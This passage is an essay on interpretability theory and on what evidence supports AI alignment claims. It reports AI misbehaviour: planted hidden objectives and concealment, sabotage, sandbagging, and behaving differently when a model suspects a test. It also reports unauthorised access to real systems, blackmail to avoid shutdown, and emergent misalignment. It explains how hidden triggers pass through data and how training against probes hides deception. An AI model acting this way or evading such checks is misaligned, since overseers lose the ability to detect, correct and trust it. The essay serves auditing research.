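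The main gap in the conjecture is between Bayesian learning, which keeps track of all settings of the weights, and gradient descent, which follows only one. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a single training run has no phase transitions in the physicist's sense, but argue that the changes during training and physicists' phase transitions both depend on how the loss varies with the weights. Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the proposal favourably but considered two pieces missing, the link to gradient descent and an account of what makes neural networks different from other models with redundant weights. Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about whether the two terms in the formula are the largest when a network has far more weights than examples. One defender expected Bayesian probabilities to be a good guide to where gradient descent tends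 to go, but granted that nobody has yet shown this.

### Following individual heads

The local learning coefficient can be useful even if the conjecture is wrong, because researchers can estimate it at any checkpoint. They make many small random changes to the weights and measure how much the loss typically rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked this estimate throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLP blocks. Flat points in the resulting curve divided training into five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, and the model converged in the fifth. Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

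In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured the complexity of individual heads in the same kind of model. They computed $\lambda$ by shifting the weights of one head while holding the rest of the model fixed. The heads' $\lambda$ curves looked alike early in training and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as induction heads and previous-token heads. In the second layer, heads with a high $\lambda$ tended to have memorised many common phrases, whereas heads with a low $\lambda$ followed simple rules.

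Wang and colleagues found finer differences by changing the text on which they measured the loss. At the end of training, two induction heads had almost the same $\lambda$ on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher $\lambda$ on computer code. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions that depended on this head included more punctuation and other code-like patterns.

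The measurements also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described. Partway through training, some first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple phrases, although ablation suggested that they still helped predict those phrases. The researchers guessed that these heads had begun to pass information to second-layer heads, and path patching supported this. One second-layer head helped the model close brackets, and for nested brackets it came to depend on the first-layer heads at about the expected time.

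This is good evidence that checkpoints can suggest where to look. Wang and colleagues say that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values of $\lambda$ alone. But nobody derived the bracket circuit from the training recipe. The theory provided a way to measure heads, and the evidence for what the heads do comes from ablation and path patching. The measurements also have a weakness, because the method assumes that the weights have reached a low point of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers trust the order of the values more than the values themselves.

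### Certifying what a description leaves out

A theory might also make circuits more trustworthy without predicting them, by showing that the details a circuit's description leaves out are safe to ignore. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to find out which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour.

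A physicist studying a magnet might replace each small block of atoms with its average, rescale the result so that it resembles the original problem, and repeat. Some effects shrink with each step and others grow. If one effect halves at every step and another grows by a fifth, then after ten steps the first is about a thousandth of its original size and the second is about six times its original size, so she can drop the first from her description but has to keep the second.

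Interpretability researchers already choose how coarse their descriptions should be, often without a principle for choosing. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary may find one feature for scientists, which a larger dictionary may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when such differences stop mattering, which in Woodward's terms is when the finer features are conditionally irrelevant, or nearly so. They also think a good description should be no finer than the structure the network has learned, because any further detail would describe noise.

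They present this as a research agenda and do not claim that networks obey renormalisation strictly. Physicists can order details by distance or energy, but a network has no obvious equivalent. Two candidates are the length of text that a feature tracks and the amount by which activations vary along a direction. The choice could determine whether a guarantee is useful, because a direction along which activations hardly vary on ordinary text may still control the response to one rare phrase, and a certificate based on typical variation would miss it.

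Such a certificate would apply to a description of the finished network. Greenspan and colleagues expect training to determine which scales are natural, but a researcher could rely on a proven limit on the omitted details without knowing how training produced those details. The certificate would therefore support the own-terms view at least as much as it supports the derivation requirement.

### One recipe, many circuits

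Even a complete theory of learning could not predict every detail of a circuit, because some details depend on the random seed. Nanda's addition network used five of the 56 available frequencies, and other seeds led to different ones. Theorists can explain why such networks learn waves, as the margin argument partly does, but a symmetry prevents them from predicting which frequencies a given network will use.

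If we multiply every number by 3, modulo 113, the task is the same with the numbers relabelled, because $3a + 3b = 3(a + b)$. A wave that had frequency 3 under the old labels has frequency 1 under the new ones. Relabelling doesn't change the probabilities of the random starting weights or training pairs, so the two frequencies must turn up equally often over many seeds. Other multipliers connect the remaining frequencies in the same way, and together they turn Nanda's five frequencies into 56 different sets, all equally likely. No theory of the training recipe could have given the actual set more than a 1 in 56 chance, though anyone can find it by examining the weights.

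The toy network that compresses six inputs into two numbers has a similar symmetry. A theorist may predict a hexagon, but the inputs can occupy its corners in 60 different arrangements, not counting rotations and reflections, and all have the same loss.

Those differences don't affect how well the network does its task, but others do. Saphra's text classifiers, for example, generalised differently from one seed to another. A theory of the recipe could at best give a probability distribution over circuits, so someone would still have to inspect the network to learn which circuit it has.

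Researchers have begun to include the seed in the theory for modular addition. For a language model, this would mean tracing the effects of billions of random numbers, and of the order of the data, through all of training. Learning mechanics simplifies the problem by ignoring this kind of detail. A calculation that kept all of it might be no easier than retraining the model, and would produce another set of weights to interpret.

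A defender of the derivation requirement could ask only that theory make a circuit likely. This is still too strict if it applies to every detail, since Nanda's frequencies were unlikely in advance and are now beyond reasonable doubt. It makes more sense for general properties. If someone reported that a linear network had learned to tell birds from fish before it could tell animals from plants, the theory would be a good reason to check both the measurement and whether the network met the theory's assumptions.

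The seed would matter less if large models all ended up with much the same mechanisms. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks with different starting weights, architectures and even types of data come to represent things similarly, and that the similarity grows as models improve. They also note that the result depends on the measure of similarity, and they leave the question open. The rotated linear networks show why the measure matters. Both place the canary, the salmon, the oak and the rose at the same distances from one another, so a measure based on distances would score the networks as identical, even though ablating a single neuron would have different effects in each.

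A distribution over circuits could still be useful. A researcher can train a hundred small networks to estimate how often a training recipe produces some mechanism, but nobody is going to train a hundred copies of the largest language models. If a theory could supply those odds, she would know better which mechanisms to test for and how surprised to be by what she found. For now she has to extrapolate from smaller models, which can mislead her, as it would have about the role of induction heads in few-shot tasks.

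## Which claims about alignment need evidence from training?

A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developers intend. A developer who calls a model aligned may be making several claims that need different evidence. Suppose a coding model sometimes reports that its program passed tests it never ran. Researchers find a feature that becomes active just before these false reports, and suppressing it stops most of them. They might then make any of five claims.

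| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism produces this behaviour on these inputs | The feature causes the false reports on 200 coding tasks | Interventions on the finished model |
| The mechanism will do so on new inputs | It will also cause false reports about medical records | Varied tests of the finished model, with checkpoints and seeds as a guide to what to try |
| The model lacks something | It has no hidden objective behind the reports | Searches with a record of finding planted examples, and evidence about what training could have produced |
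| The trait came from a certain part of training | It came from coding exercises with careless automatic graders | Training runs with and without that part, or a good substitute |
| The next model will share the trait | Its successor will also make false reports | Results from several models, and details of how the next one's training will differ |

The own-terms view is strongest on the first claim. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report released with the model. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, as it acts, that the actions are transgressive. Training records could not show what was active in the model at those times. As the causal ladder implies, researchers would have to intervene on the model to show that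 this awareness affects its behavior, but that too would require only the finished weights.

A claim that something is absent is much harder to support, because suppressing one feature cannot show that there are no others. The best evidence of how well auditors can detect such things comes from models in which researchers have planted something for them to find.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automatic graders developers use in training, would score highly, and to conceal this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts.

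*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, while the fourth, which failed, could only prompt the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, stresses in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of them made productive use of interpretability. But the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth had access to neither, so the result cannot show how much each contributed.

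AI agents can help with this because researchers can run them through the same game many times and compare their tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, examine its internals and search its training data by meaning. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and it often failed because it kept pursuing an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

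In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. This is only a quirk, and an auditor has to work out what it has in common with the model's other quirks to identify the objective. A search of the training data could reveal the connection, because the model had learned about the graders' supposed preferences from documents in that data.

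Someone wrote those documents to plant the objective, so training data probably looks more useful here than it would in a real audit. If an objective arose unintentionally, there might be no such document to find. Anthropic also warns that it developed its agents on the same game it used to test them.

### Audits in 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues tested what an agent could find without seeing any training data. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, producing 56 models in all. The agent had ten guesses at each model's behaviour.

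With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined or altered the target's internals did less well. Among models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations.

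These figures partly reflect how well the agent used its tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have followed up on that clue.

Another planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, while treating everyone else normally. No tool that used the model's internals helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The users resembled those in the training data, so the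 agent had recovered part of the model's training history from the finished weights.

Auditors can sometimes detect sabotage from a model's behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. The agent alone caught only one saboteur, because its averages and summaries obscured the evidence about the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

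The saboteurs made no attempt to hide, so the audit supports only the claim that Anthropic would probably notice a model that was openly sabotaging it. Other work suggests that concealment makes detection much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

### What developers report

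Developers now use interpretability to look for such problems in the models they release. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features that Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder, including "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are easy to misread, since even random networks yield features that score well for interpretability. They are more useful when researchers can connect them to the model's behavior.

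Anthropic tried to make that connection for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of treating the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. The objection is fair, because if a model refuses to cheat when it suspects a test but would have refused anyway, its awareness does no harm to the audit.

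Outsiders can measure part of this effect just by sending prompts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent of the time when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task and a very blatant hint.

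Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses evidence about training. It argues that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and gives four supporting claims.

| Source of evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
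| The specific training processes behind these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Anthropic thus gives the training process some weight in a claim that something is absent, but less than it gives the assessment of the models themselves. It presumably expects the four to be stronger together than any one alone.

Incidents can outweigh all of this evidence. In several cybersecurity evaluations, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorised access to real systems. Because of these incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

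Anthropic then searched its records for more incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious. This is good evidence of what happened in those transcripts, but weaker evidence of what the models would do elsewhere. The fourth incident also shows that a search can miss cases when relevant records are left out.

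### Data that a model never saw

Among claims that a model lacks something, training records are most useful for claims that it lacks knowledge. For example, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about the removed material but did as well on unrelated questions as models trained on unfiltered data.

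A model that has learned to withhold its knowledge would also do poorly on such questions. Fine-tuning helps distinguish withheld knowledge from missing knowledge, because models that have only learned to suppress information often recover it after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the dangerous material, and the models resisted far longer than ones that had received standard safeguards after ordinary training. The claim that the knowledge is absent therefore rests on both the filter, which explains why it should be missing, and the fine-tuning attack on the finished model, which tests whether it is.

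The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering might not make a chatbot with a search engine any safer. A filter can also miss dangerous documents, and a sufficiently capable model might work out what the removed documents contained. Researchers at Anthropic have explored a different method, in which training confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the weights so that developers can remove it afterwards.

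Filtering training data provides weaker evidence for claims about a model's objectives than for claims about its knowledge. A developer can list the topics a bioweapons expert has to know, but nobody has a list of the texts from which a model could acquire the objective of deceiving people.

### Where a trait came from

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a trait can have an unexpected source. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

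They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The comparison is strong evidence about the source of the misalignment, because the two training sets contained the same code but differed in what the user asked for. Studying a single finished model could not have provided this evidence. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found broad misalignment in other conditions too, including in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

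*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) examines why a model would become malicious in general instead of just writing bad code by comparing the two outcomes. A model can learn the narrow behaviour if the loss includes a term that discourages wider changes. Without that term, training favours general misalignment, which achieves a lower loss and holds up better when the model is perturbed.

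Claims about the origin of a trait in a large commercial model usually rest on weaker evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. One problem was that the model sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. A news report, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, quotes the company's explanation that the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic found that training on new stories about ethical AI was the best remedy. This makes the explanation more plausible but does not establish it, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A direct test would be to train the model again without the science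 fiction, which would be extremely expensive.

Researchers have methods that take less compute to estimate what a piece of training data contributed, but Biderman and colleagues point out that these methods estimate two different things. Some estimate what would happen if developers changed the data, reshuffled it and trained again, which is more useful for planning the next model. Others estimate how much an example affected this particular model, given the order of its training data, which is more useful for explaining the present model. Examples from late in training tend to have more influence, so a story could matter a great deal in the actual run and very little on average across reshuffled runs.

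### Predicting what data will do

A model's internals can also help to predict the effect of data before anyone trains on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. The researchers find it by comparing the activations when the model shows the trait with those when it does not. For a dataset of $n$ questions and answers, they then calculate

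$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - a_i') \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, $a_i$ is the model's average activation on the dataset's answer to question $i$, and $a_i'$ is its average activation on the answer it would have given itself. If the dataset's answers lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, fine-tuning on them should make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that such differences predicted how models changed, and could flag individual examples as well as whole datasets. So the most useful thing to know about the data came from running it through the weights.

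Claiming that the next model will share a trait means making a prediction about a model nobody has trained yet. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The forecaster learned from the 12 weaker models and was then tested on predicting which failures would increase when the 5 strongest were fine-tuned on datasets it had not seen. An AI auditor read each dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how common each failure was and how often the target model already showed it.

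When a failure increased in one case but not in another, the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and leading AI models that read a sample of the data scored between 48 and 65 per cent. The forecaster also did better than a simple one that had weaker models' results after fine-tuning on the same data. Looking at the next model's data as well as its predecessors should therefore help predict its behaviour.

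These forecasts were about fine-tuning, and the researchers measured the failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecaster to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on those questions but little better in open-ended conversations. The method is a reasonable way to decide what to test in a new model, but it is too unreliable to replace the tests.

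### What a search of the data can miss

All of this assumes that someone who reads the data can recognise what is wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this assumption can fail completely. They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists became fond of owls too, though the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, happened when the two models started from the same weights, probably because copying the first model's outputs, on any subject, then moves the second model's weights towards the first's.

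A reader would find no reference to owls in those lists, but with a record of which model wrote them and what that model was like, the auditor would know where to look. Treutlein and colleagues may have seen a similar effect in their saboteurs, which they made by telling a model to sabotage Anthropic, removing that instruction from the transcripts and training on what remained. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

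Checking each dataset separately can mislead an auditor as well. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists, which the first model had written for other users without the German instruction. The second model now answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never to prompts that mentioned other names.

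Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, in which the tendency to speak German is

$$u \times \text{task} + v \times \text{trigger}$$

"Task" is 1 if the user wants a list of numbers, and "trigger" is 1 if the user is Michael. Their weights are $u$ and $v$. In the first dataset both variables are always 1, so training can fix only the sum $u + v$, and a penalty on large weights tends to favour the task. The harmless lists include the task but no German, which forces $u$ towards 0. $v$ then has to produce the whole effect, so the name triggers German even when the user hasn't asked for numbers.

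The same thing happened with misalignment, but the effect was smaller. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grader. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time under that instruction, much like the untrained model. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate to 16 per cent.

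An auditor who trained a small model on each dataset separately and found each harmless could still be wrong about the mixture. Data can also be harmful without looking harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with training data that passed safety screening but still made a model misaligned. Training records are still useful. If one dataset in a mixture always mentions Michael, an auditor can try that name on the finished model, which she would never have guessed to do otherwise.

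### When training has optimised against the test

An auditor also needs to know whether training used the test she is relying on. Sheshadri and colleagues' models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked directly. Training the models not to confess made confessions much rarer, especially with the stronger of the two methods, but the behaviours remained. Before that training, a denial would have been some evidence that a model had no planted behaviour, but afterwards it was much weaker evidence.

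Readings of a model's internals can lose their value in the same way. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects deception in the activations, and penalises the model during training whenever the probe responds. The penalty falls if the model becomes honest, but also if it continues to deceive people and represents the deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. A low reading after training is therefore compatible with either outcome. Training ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest reading creates a milder form of the same problem.

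Training against one test may weaken others. The stronger training method in AuditBench targeted what the models said, not their activations, but on models trained this way, the investigator still did worse with tools that used the models' internals than with chat alone, by between 3 and 4 percentage points on average. *Alignment Forecasting* similarly warns that repeating safety training until a model passes its evaluations may teach it to hide its misalignment.

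Training history therefore matters here, even though it adds no information about the model's behaviour once the weights are known. The weights determine what the probe will read, but how strongly a low reading counts as evidence about deception depends on how the model came to produce it. If two models give identical readings, the auditor should put more trust in the one whose developer never trained against the probe. She can seldom identify that model from the weights alone, but she could usually do so from the training code.

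### A worked check: "this model has no hidden objective"

Suppose an auditor has to check this claim before a release. Nobody can check it as stated, because there is no complete list of objectives to look for, so she narrows it to the claim that the model is not trying, across most of its work, to undermine its developer's safety research. An objective that appears only after a rare trigger needs a separate check. Anthropic's risk report also treats the two cases separately.

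She puts the chance of such an objective at 5 per cent, judging from earlier models. This number and the ones that follow are invented. Her audit of the model's behaviour catches 60 per cent of planted saboteurs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent models. It finds nothing. A guilty model would pass 40 per cent of the time and an innocent one 90 per cent, so the odds of a hidden objective become

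$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.40}{0.90} \approx 0.023$$

or a probability of about 2.3 per cent. If the audit had flagged the model, the probability would have risen to 24 per cent, which is enough to delay the release but far from proof.

Now suppose she learns that the developer trained the model against this audit, and she estimates that the audit would catch only 15 per cent of saboteurs trained this way. A saboteur would then pass 85 per cent of the time, so her clean result lowers the probability that the model is a saboteur only from 5 to 4.7 per cent. She should therefore first ask whether the model was trained against the audit. The table gives the rest of her plan.

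| Evidence | Possible result | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| **Finished model** | | |
| Repeat the audit with hints of a test added or removed | The model behaves worse without the hints | The clean audit counts for much less |
| Look for features linked to deception, then suppress or strengthen them | Suppressing one exposes sabotage on ordinary tasks | The claim is probably false |
| Have the model write users' messages and continue plain text | It writes about a secret goal | She has a lead to test, but no proof |
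| **Training records** | | |
| The measurements used in training or to choose between versions | They include one of her tests | She needs a test the developer did not use |
| The sources of the data, including any models that wrote it | One was a misaligned model with the same starting weights | She should suspect the same traits in this one |
| The full mixture of data | One dataset has an unusual name or instruction throughout | She tries it as a trigger |
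| Checkpoints from before and after each stage | A worrying feature appears during one stage | She searches that stage's data and rewards |
| Transcripts from reinforcement learning | Training rewarded sabotage or cheating | The starting figure of 5 per cent was too low |

If several tests find nothing, she can't simply multiply their effects together, because a model that recognises tests might pass all of them for the same reason. Clean training records don't prove that an objective is absent either, since the number lists would also have looked clean. The records are mainly useful for deciding where else to look and how far to trust the tests she has already run.

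Checkpoints can also reveal a weakness in the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a checkpoint of an Anthropic model that was very willing to take part in a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment. It proposes that outside evaluators examine checkpoints for scheming and evaluation awareness, and track how these change. A checkpoint with a known fault would test our auditor's methods more realistically than a model with a planted fault. She would still have to test the final model, because later training could have removed the fault or hidden it.

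Most outsiders have much less to work with. Someone who can download the weights can run every test in the upper half of the table. They can also compare the model with its version from before fine-tuning, if the developer has released it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent compared the activations of two such versions and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data more accurately than it could by prompting. Someone with only a chat window can still vary the hints of a test, as peralice did.

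Some reviewers have only the developer's report to work from. This was the case when METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument but cannot check the evidence behind it.

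An outsider who finds sabotage has refuted the claim, whatever the training record shows. If she finds nothing, her conclusion has to allow for what she doesn't know about the training. Suppose she ran the same audit as our auditor and thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained the model against it. A model with a hidden objective would then pass 62.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result lowers her probability of a hidden objective from 5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. If the developer showed her that it had never trained against the audit, the same result would lower that probability to 2.3 per cent.
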